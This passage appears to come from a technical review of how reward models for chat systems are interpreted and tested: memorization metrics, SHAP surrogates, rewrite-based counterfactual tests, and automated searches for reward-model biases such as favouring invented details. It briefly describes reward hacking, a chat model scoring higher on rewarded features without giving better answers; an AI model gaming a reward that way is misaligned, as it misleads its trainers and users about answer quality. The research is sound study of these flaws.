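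Repetition could also explain part of the effect on counterfactual memorization (CM). Zhang and colleagues found that texts with more near-duplicates had lower CM, with a correlation of −0.39 among texts that had any, because models trained without a text had still seen its duplicates. In Community Alignment, a held-out user's prompt and responses may remain in the training data through other users. If the researchers applied their formulas to prompts that only one user saw, those pairs automatically got the largest margin and zero entropy, so the two features would partly measure whether a prompt was repeated. A regression restricted to repeated prompts, with the number of users as an extra feature, would help separate the effect of repetition from the effects of margin and entropy.

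### Model identity and recruitment wave

In PRISM, the names of the chat models that wrote the responses have the largest SHAP values of any block. The reward models favour some chat models over others. When a person rejected the favoured model's response, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models recognize the chat models' idiosyncrasies and memorize the exceptions.

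Other evidence makes this plausible. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found one toward model-specific styles. But in PRISM, the reward models rank the chat models in largely the same order as users do, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. Some chat models write better answers, and the 84 features don't include accuracy, so the regression may credit the model's name with differences in quality that a reward model should detect. The regression can't distinguish the effect of quality from a preference for recognisable quirks.

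TM was also lower when the same chat model wrote both responses. In PRISM, one model writes both mainly after the first turn, so TM may be lower because the responses are more alike or because the conversation before them is longer.

The corresponding finding on Community Alignment concerns users with at most a secondary education, who make up about 14 percent of users and nearly all come from a second recruitment wave. Their pairs have a slope of −0.59 for TM, −0.82 for TG and +0.34 for CM. The researchers interpret this as memorization of the trait.

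Random choices would produce the same pattern. If some users click through the task without reading, no model can predict their choices, so TG stays near 0.5. Training on their pairs lets the model memorize some of their answers, which raises TM, though perhaps not as far as for other users. TM and TG are then both low and CM is high, even though the reward model has learned nothing about education or recruitment. To test this, one could check how consistently these users choose when they see similar responses again, or compare them with better-educated users from the second wave, who make up about 1 percent of users.

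### Length and complexity

On PRISM, the complexity block has a mean absolute value of 0.15 for TM and 0.36 for TG. The number of distinct words contributes the most. Held-out pairs are easier for the reward models when the chosen response is longer and more complex. Training on a pair weakens this relationship. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralization, meaning that the reward models rely on length for unseen pairs and memorize the exceptions.

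The sparse autoencoder gave a similar result. Its features for PRISM pairs with high CM describe brief chosen responses, sometimes only a single word. This is not independent confirmation, because the autoencoder's training used TM and TG.

The direction is clear only on PRISM. On Community Alignment, complexity also has a larger mean absolute value for TG than for TM, but the correlations between feature and SHAP value for TG are +0.43 for the number of tokens, −0.24 for distinct words and −0.30 for sentences. Because their signs differ, these correlations do not show an overall preference for longer responses.

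A larger effect on TG than on TM also doesn't show that a feature is a shortcut. Imagine a reward model that scores responses only by accuracy, trained on data in which people sometimes picked the less accurate response by mistake. On held-out pairs, it agrees with people when they chose the more accurate response and disagrees when they didn't. After training on the pairs, it has memorized many of the mistakes, so accuracy matters less for TM. By the study's criterion, accuracy would be an overgeneralized heuristic. Calling length an overgeneralized heuristic requires evidence that the reward models favour it more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues made that comparison, which isn't part of the surrogate regressions.

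If the targets were plain probabilities, the sigmoid would also shrink the effect on TM, because most trained pairs already have probabilities near 1. Log odds would avoid this problem, so the missing unit matters here.

The SHAP values are harder to reconcile with how well each block predicts the targets by itself. For TG on PRISM, complexity has the second-largest SHAP values, after the chat model's identity, but its R² alone is 0.00. Preference margin has a mean absolute SHAP value of only 0.11, but its R² alone is 0.30. If the blocks contributed independently, the SHAP values and the full surrogate's R² of 0.52 would imply standalone R² values of about 0.15 for complexity and 0.01 for margin.

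The paper does not discuss the discrepancy. Correlations between blocks could cause it, if complexity has an effect only when other features are held constant. For complexity to have no predictive value on its own, though, the other features would have to cancel its effect almost exactly. The separate regressions may also have failed to fit, or the SHAP values may depend on combinations of features that rarely occur. Rare combinations are a more serious problem with marginal SHAP, which the researchers may have used despite the label "conditional". Their code, in a repository named rm-shortcuts, should show which kind they used.

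Other studies give better evidence of length bias itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues found it by padding responses, and Fein and colleagues report that it persists in their five reward models. The additional claim from the surrogate, that the bias is weaker on pairs a model has trained on, depends on SHAP values that do not match the complexity block's own R².

### Compliance and refusal

On PRISM, whether a response complies with the request has some of the largest slopes of any annotated feature:

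| Feature | Pairs where only one response has it | Slope for TM | Slope for TG | Slope for CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 35% | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| Partial compliance | 23% | 0.14 | 0.39 | −0.25 |
| Refusal | 1.7% | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| Disclaimer | 2.1% | −0.12 | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| Meta-commentary | 12% | −0.11 | −0.22 | 0.11 |
| Adopts the user's framing | 15% | −0.07 | −0.18 | 0.12 |

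Compliance changes sign when the responses swap positions, so its slopes provide information about the reward models themselves. The reward models score compliant responses higher than non-compliant ones with the same measured features. The slopes do not show whether the models prefer compliance regardless of the request, because the annotated features describe only the responses.

The researchers also conclude that reward models generalize to compliance "but must memorize refusals". The slopes support the claim about compliance better than the claim about refusals. Pairs in which people chose the refusal are harder for the reward models, but training on them helps barely more than it does for other pairs (the slope for CM is only 0.02). Disclaimers and meta-commentary, which often accompany a partial refusal, fit the conclusion better. Community Alignment has only about 14 relevant pairs,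 too few to settle the question, and the researchers warn that such rare differences make the SHAP values there unreliable.

The three sycophancy features together matter little, but one has an unexpected negative slope (−0.18). Held-out reward models tend to score a response lower if it adopts the user's framing without question. People chose some of these responses anyway, and the models had to learn those choices in training. The negative slope runs against the common worry that reward models favour sycophancy, although it depends on labels from a small language model.

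### Noise and the repetition with a larger model

TG is an average over only five reward models, so it depends partly on chance differences between training runs. Verhoeven and colleagues do not report how large these differences were. If the probability that a model gives to the human choice had a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, the standard error would be 0.2/√5 = 0.09 for TG and 0.2/√20 = 0.04 for TM. For CM it would be 0.10, since the errors of both averages contribute. If the true CM also had a standard deviation of 0.10 across pairs, half of the measured variance would be noise, and no surrogate could be expected to exceed an R² of 0.50. The R² of 0.39 on PRISM would then be quite good.

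Zhang and colleagues trained far more models, 400 per dataset, each on a random quarter of the texts, so an average text was in about 100 training sets and missing from 300. They then ranked the texts by memorization using separate groups of these language models. Rankings from small groups were unstable, and agreement between groups began to level off near 1 only with about 96 models per group. Their texts and models were different, so 96 is not a requirement for reward models, but 25 runs are probably too few to trust the CM of a single pair. Noise affects averages over thousands of pairs much less, so it is a greater problem for rare features than for length or compliance.

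To check whether the results depend on the size of the reward model, the researchers repeated the analysis on PRISM with Llama-3.2-3B, using only eight training runs and two held-out runs per pair. TM, TG and CM all correlated strongly with the smaller model's values. TM was slightly higher, which suggests a little more memorization, while TG hardly improved. Model identity, preference margin, complexity and, to a lesser extent, the behaviours block were again the best predictors of CM.

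The larger model's SHAP values were consistently smaller, which the researchers attribute to noise from having fewer runs. Noise in the target can flatten the slopes of a least-squares regression if the surrogate is regularised or the target has been rescaled to a fixed variance, but not by itself. If neither is the case, the larger model may really depend less on these features.

The researchers draw no conclusions from this repetition about reward models with more than 10 billion parameters. The associations are also still not causal estimates, which they say would require controlled edits to the models' internal representations. The repetition used the same pairs and features, so an unmeasured difference in quality between chat models, for example, would affect the SHAP values of both reward models in the same way.

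## Testing attributions on the reward model itself

A reward model can score any text, so a researcher can test a surrogate's estimate by editing responses and scoring them again. Suppose the surrogate estimates that compliance adds 1.2 points. The researcher draws a random sample of responses and has a language model rewrite each compliant one as a refusal and each refusal as a compliant answer. The reward model scores both versions, and the measured effect is the average score of the compliant versions minus that of the refusals.

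### What the surrogate predicts for an edit

The researcher shouldn't compare this effect with 1.2 directly, because a rewrite changes several features at once. Suppose the surrogate also subtracts 0.5 points for an apology and adds 0.01 points per word. Turning a refusal into an answer might remove an apology and add 60 words, so the surrogate predicts a rise of 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.3 points. To get this prediction for real rewrites, the researcher doesn't need SHAP values, and can measure all the features in both versions, run the surrogate on each, and subtract the original's predicted score from the rewrite's.

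If the scores rise by only 1.4 points on average, the surrogate's prediction is 0.9 points too high, but we can't tell from the average which feature is responsible. Regressing the measured changes on the feature changes can separate the effects, because some refusals contain no apology and some answers are longer than others. If the measured changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of their average over 400 rewrites is 0.1.

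The researcher should check whether the predicted and measured changes agree for individual responses as well as on average, because a surrogate can be right on average and still be wrong about both harmful and harmless requests.

The surrogates in Verhoeven and colleagues' study are harder to test this way because their targets depend on which response in a pair a human chose, and nobody has chosen between an edited response and its alternative. A researcher can still measure how an edit changes the score gap, averaged over the models that did not train on the pair. Testing a claim about memorization would require training new reward models on altered data, because none of the existing ones trained on the edited text.

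### Rewriting twice

A language model told to change one property usually changes others too. *RATE* illustrates this with a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typos. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, then rewrote the result to begin with a vowel again:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
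| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being told to. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither has typos.

To see why this works, suppose the score is a sum a + b, where a depends on the attribute and b depends on whatever else the rewriter changes. Let a₁ be the value of a with the attribute and a₀ the value without it. For a response that has the attribute, the two comparisons give:

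original − rewrite = (a₁ − a₀) + (b₀ − b′)

second rewrite − first rewrite = (a₁ − a₀) + (b″ − b′)

b₀ belongs to the original, b′ to the first rewrite and b″ to the second. In the example, b₀ − b′ is −2. If the rewriter's side effects are the same on average in both directions, b″ − b′ averages zero, leaving only the attribute's effect. For responses that lack the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the order of subtraction is reversed.

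The correction can change the sign of an estimate. One reward model gave a score of 0.113 to a short explanation of why shaking our limbs after stretching feels good. It gave 0.127 to GPT-4o's longer version, which suggests that length raises the score. But when GPT-4o shortened that version again, the score rose to 0.138, so comparing the two rewrites suggests that length lowers it. The reward model seems to score GPT-4o's prose higher than the original's at either length.

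The researchers tested their estimator in cases where they had good reason to expect an effect of about zero. In the first case, they added typos only to film reviews that begin with a vowel. As they increased the share of misspelled words, the estimated effect of beginning with a vowel became more negative, both in a simple comparison of the original reviews and in the estimate from one rewrite. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

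In the second case, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and asked how much length affected its output. They selected about 9,000 reviews and raised the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50 to 100 percent. In the simple comparison, length appeared to have a growing effect. Both rewriting estimates stayed close to zero, although the one from a single rewrite drifted downwards.

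On leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the method using two rewrites, and smaller effects of sentiment. *RATE* suggests that length bias may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that padding helps, because they added redundant phrases, whereas GPT-4o could lengthen answers in any way. A surrogate that attributes reward to length could be right about one kind of lengthening and wrong about the other.

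### When the second rewrite cannot undo the first

Rewriting twice can fail when the first rewrite deletes the information that made a response helpful and the second cannot restore it, a weakness that matters for compliance. GPT-4o reduced a helpful summary about treatments for anxiety, which scored 0.164, to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When told to make this more helpful, it asked for more details, and that response scored 0.040. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore +0.117 with one rewrite but −0.007 with two.

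The same thing happens when a language model turns an answer into a refusal. The second rewrite has to contain a new answer, so the result depends on how well the rewriter answers the question. For such attributes, it makes sense to report both estimates and check how far the twice-rewritten text's score is from the original's.

Side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite don't cancel either. If GPT-4o adds a friendly opening whenever it makes a response comply but never when it makes one refuse, the estimated effect of compliance includes the opening's effect on the score. The derivation also assumes that a and b are additive. If typos affect the score more in an answer than in a refusal, correcting them changes the estimated effect of compliance.

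*RATE* also estimates the effect separately for responses that originally have the attribute and those that lack it, and the two estimates can differ substantially. Comparing them is a useful check on a linear surrogate, which predicts the same effect for both groups when the other features stay fixed. If compliance adds 2.0 points to responses that already comply but would add only 0.4 to those that refuse, a coefficient of 1.2 could match the average effect but be wrong for both groups.

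Cost is a minor obstacle. The researchers spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each. At that price, testing all 84 of Verhoeven and colleagues' features on 500 responses each would cost about $100 if the responses were about as long as the reviews, plus the cost of checking the rewrites.

### Edits that reverse a preference

One can also look for edits that reverse a reward model's preference between two responses, rather than measure a change in points. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) does this with 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and avoiding an answer. For each attribute, GPT-4o marked the relevant words in a response and edited the text around them, making the higher-scoring response worse and the lower-scoring one better. An edit that reverses the preference is a counterfactual, and one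 that leaves it unchanged is a semifactual.

They tested the method on three reward models from OpenAssistant, with 150 pairs from each of three datasets. They found at least one reversing edit for each response in 69 percent of the harmlessness pairs and 80 percent of the helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. When GPT-4o edited the responses without an assigned attribute, the figures were 22 and 21 percent. Reversals were rarer in HelpSteer2, whose responses run to about 800 words, and the method succeeded in 33 percent of pairs there, compared with 4 percent for edits without an attribute.

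Jiang and colleagues described each reward model as a whole by counting how often editing each attribute reversed the preference. Two of their reward models appear to be the ones Revel and colleagues had studied with a linear surrogate, since the developer, size and training history match. Only the later of the two had trained on HH-RLHF, and in Revel and colleagues' regression this training raised the coefficients for harmlessness and refusal.

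When Jiang and colleagues edited the preferred responses in harmlessness pairs to make them worse, the later model reacted most to harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity and neutrality. Its ranking of the 15 attributes was almost uncorrelated with the rankings of the other two models, which correlated at 0.68 with each other. Of these studies' tests, this one comes closest to checking a surrogate's findings by intervention. It supports the direction of the change in the coefficients, but not their size.

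Reversal rates can't confirm a coefficient measured in points because they also depend on the original score gap. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 1 point reverses the preference if the gap was 0.8, but not if it was 1.2. A reward model with smaller gaps will therefore seem more sensitive to everything. This may be why one model seemed much more sensitive than the others to every attribute when GPT-4o improved the lower-scoring HelpSteer2 responses.

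Individual edits also revealed behaviour that an average would hide. When GPT-4o edited a response that declined to discuss betting on dog fights to make it disrespectful to the user, the later model gave it a higher score. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful edits in two reward models with 8 billion parameters.

### Testing a reason in both directions

He and colleagues trained a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's preference, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". They tested each reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A reason passes both tests if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score, by any amount. The researchers used the results as training data, with reasons that passed both tests as the preferred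 examples.

They then tested three reasons for each of 300 new pairs. The table gives the percentage that passed in both directions, using the best of three trained explainers for each reward model:

| Reward model | Attributes from a fixed list | Reasons from GPT-4o | Reasons from the trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 45% |

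More than half of the explainer's reasons failed, even though it had trained on feedback from the same kind of test. The failures seem to include reasons that could not be tested, for instance because both responses already had the behaviour, so a failure does not always mean that the reason was false. If edits changed the scores at random, about half of the additions would succeed, but on FsfairX only 27 percent did for attributes from the fixed list.

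The test may also pass irrelevant reasons. A response with an unusually high score probably gets some of that score from details of its wording, so almost any edit is likely to lower it. Likewise, an edit to a low-scoring response is likely to raise its score. To correct for this, one would make irrelevant edits of the same size and count how often they pass. He et al. used random edits as a control when judging the quality of their rewrites, but not when calculating these success rates.

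A rewrite that looks good can still change more than the intended behaviour. One prompt asked why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response contradicted itself about whether they have wings. Adding the sentence "No—cattle cannot fly" raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. In the higher-scoring response, the rewriter moved the statement that cattle cannot fly from the beginning to a later sentence, and the score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. Both edits count as successes, but the first changed the clarity of the facts as well as the directness, while the second mostly changed the directness. The effect a surrogate attributes to directness should therefore be compared with the drop of 1.3 points rather than the rise of 2.7.

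Retraining offers another kind of evidence. He and colleagues added suspected biases, such as padding and overly assertive wording, to rejected responses and fine-tuned the reward models to keep preferring the chosen responses. FsfairX's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such biases, rose from 70.2 to 77.8 percent. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8 percent, so only 3 points of the gain came from targeting the biases. For the Skywork model, targeting the biases added only 0.4 points over ordinary data.

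### Finding biases that nobody listed

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model look for properties that a surrogate's list of features might leave out. It read sampled responses with their scores and proposed attributes that might raise the reward. Other language models then rewrote responses with and without each attribute. The search kept attributes that raised the reward but made responses worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then generated and tested variations of those attributes.

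The researchers studied Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. They searched over 20 topics, then tested 17 candidates on new prompts with rewrites from three language models. Ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics, which few researchers would have included in a list of features.

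The researchers found a broader bias by following up another candidate. When users asked about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher rewards to answers with an invented quotation from an official. The researchers then tested invented details in general. These raised the reward by 2.52 points (with a 95 percent margin of 0.51), although the judge preferred those answers only 16 percent of the time. The search may therefore describe a bias too narrowly, much as a surrogate may credit a feature that only occurs alongside the one that affects the reward.

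Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of common formatting on two sets of prompts:

| Formatting | Broad mix of prompts | Requests for how-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

A surrogate fitted to the broad mix could correctly give lists a coefficient of about zero and still underestimate their effect in how-to guides by 2.3 points. To capture that difference, it would need an interaction between lists and the type of request. Rewriting tests on a broad mix can hide the same difference, so a researcher should run them on the kinds of prompts that the claim covers.

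Wang and colleagues define each pair as two separate rewrites of the same response, one with the attribute and one without. Both rewrites start from the full text, which avoids the problem of lost information. But if the response already lacks the attribute, a rewriter asked to remove it may return the text unchanged. The pair then consists of an original and a rewrite, so the rewriter's side effects no longer cancel.

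### Planting a known bias

None of these four studies compares a surrogate's SHAP values with measured effects on the reward model. The agreement between Revel and colleagues' coefficients and the later edits is indirect and comes from two separate papers.

Only Wang and colleagues planted biases to see whether their method would find them. They chose three attributes that simple text patterns can detect: section headers, lists, and openings such as "Sure". They changed the reward by a fixed amount whenever a response had the attribute, and added random noise. The language model often identified the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. It did best when the sampled responses included many with the attribute and many without it.

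However, this tested only the first step of the search, with ten trials per setting. Success with a very weak signal is also hard to interpret, because a language model might suggest lists or headers regardless of the scores. A control with no planted bias would show how often this happens.

A researcher could also test a surrogate by planting a bias, but the test is too easy if the surrogate is linear and has an exact feature for that bias. Suppose the researcher adds 1 point to the score of every response that contains a list, then refits a surrogate that has a feature for lists. Least-squares coefficients are linear in the target, so the new coefficients are the old ones plus those from regressing the list feature on all the features, which are 1 for lists and 0 for everything else. The coefficient for lists therefore rises by exactly 1, even if confounding had made the old one completely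 wrong.

The test is more informative if the surrogate's features don't capture the planted property exactly. If the property is measured with noisy labels from a language model, the rise in its coefficient shows how much of a real effect the surrogate recovers. If the features omit the property, the researcher can see which other features get credit for it. For example, a researcher could add a bonus for correct answers to the reward, leave correctness out of the features, and see how much of the bonus the surrogate attributes to length.

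Planting the bias in the training data would be more realistic. For instance, the researcher could relabel pairs so that responses with lists win more often, then train a new reward model on them. The network would have to learn the bias from the text, and might instead learn a preference for short lines or bullet characters. The researcher can use rewrites to measure what it learned and compare this with the surrogate's SHAP values. Training a second model on the original labels would show which effects come from the relabelling.

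### Explanations without a surrogate

SHAP on tokens, as in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, avoids the surrogate's fitting error because every payoff comes from the reward model. But most of the masked versions are broken sentences that no chat model would write, so the reward model's scores for them may be arbitrary, much like a surrogate's predictions for combinations of features that never occur. Rewriting the text instead of masking tokens keeps it readable but has side effects.

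Token-level credit can still help interpret a rewriting test. If refusing lowers the score by 2 points and most of the negative credit falls on the apology, the researcher might next test refusals without one. Token-level credit can't replace the test, because a refusal may also score poorly for what it leaves out.

Another approach uses the network's internal activations. The reward head multiplies the last layer's activations h by fixed weights w, so the score is w·h plus a constant. In a transformer, h is the sum of what each layer has added, apart from a final rescaling. The score therefore splits into one contribution per layer, without masking text or fitting a second model.

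A layer's direct contribution to the reward can differ from its full effect, because changing an early layer's output also changes the inputs to later layers, which may strengthen or offset the change. Researchers measure the full effect with activation patching, which replaces a layer's activations with those from another text and reruns the rest of the network. A layer can contribute little directly and still have a large effect through later layers, so attributions along the reward head need checking with patching, just as a surrogate's attributions need checking with rewritten texts. Reward-head attribution and patching both identify parts of the network, but someone still has to work out whether a part responds to compliance, politeness or something else.

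### Building a readable reward model instead

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice and medicine, instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, she argued, and one that doesn't match perfectly must be wrong for some inputs. She also argued that readable models often predict as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured features.

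The first part of the argument applies to surrogates for reward models. The second is harder to apply, because a response is text, not a table of features. Movva and colleagues' readable features predicted human choices less well than trained reward models did, especially on HH-RLHF, so replacing the reward model with a regression on such features would lose a good deal of accuracy. It would also be risky in reinforcement learning, because a chat model could score higher on the rewarded features without giving better answers.

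*Preference learning in shades of gray* gives the reward model readable features alongside the text. This allows an exact test that isn't possible with a surrogate. The researcher can change the politeness feature without changing the text, then change how polite the text is without changing the feature. The first change measures the feature's direct effect on the score, and the second measures how much the model still responds to politeness through the text. If the second effect is large, SHAP values for the feature understate the role of politeness, and the part of the model that processes the text remains opaque.

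*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* presents a reward model that computes its score from a sparse autoencoder's features, so a developer can list the features behind a particular score without fitting a surrogate. The list doesn't show why a given text activates those features, because the language model that activates them is still opaque. For example, a feature described as responding to ethical considerations might respond mainly to words such as "privacy" and "respect". The developer could test this by rewriting responses to keep the ethical point but avoid those words, then checking whether the feature's activation and the score change.
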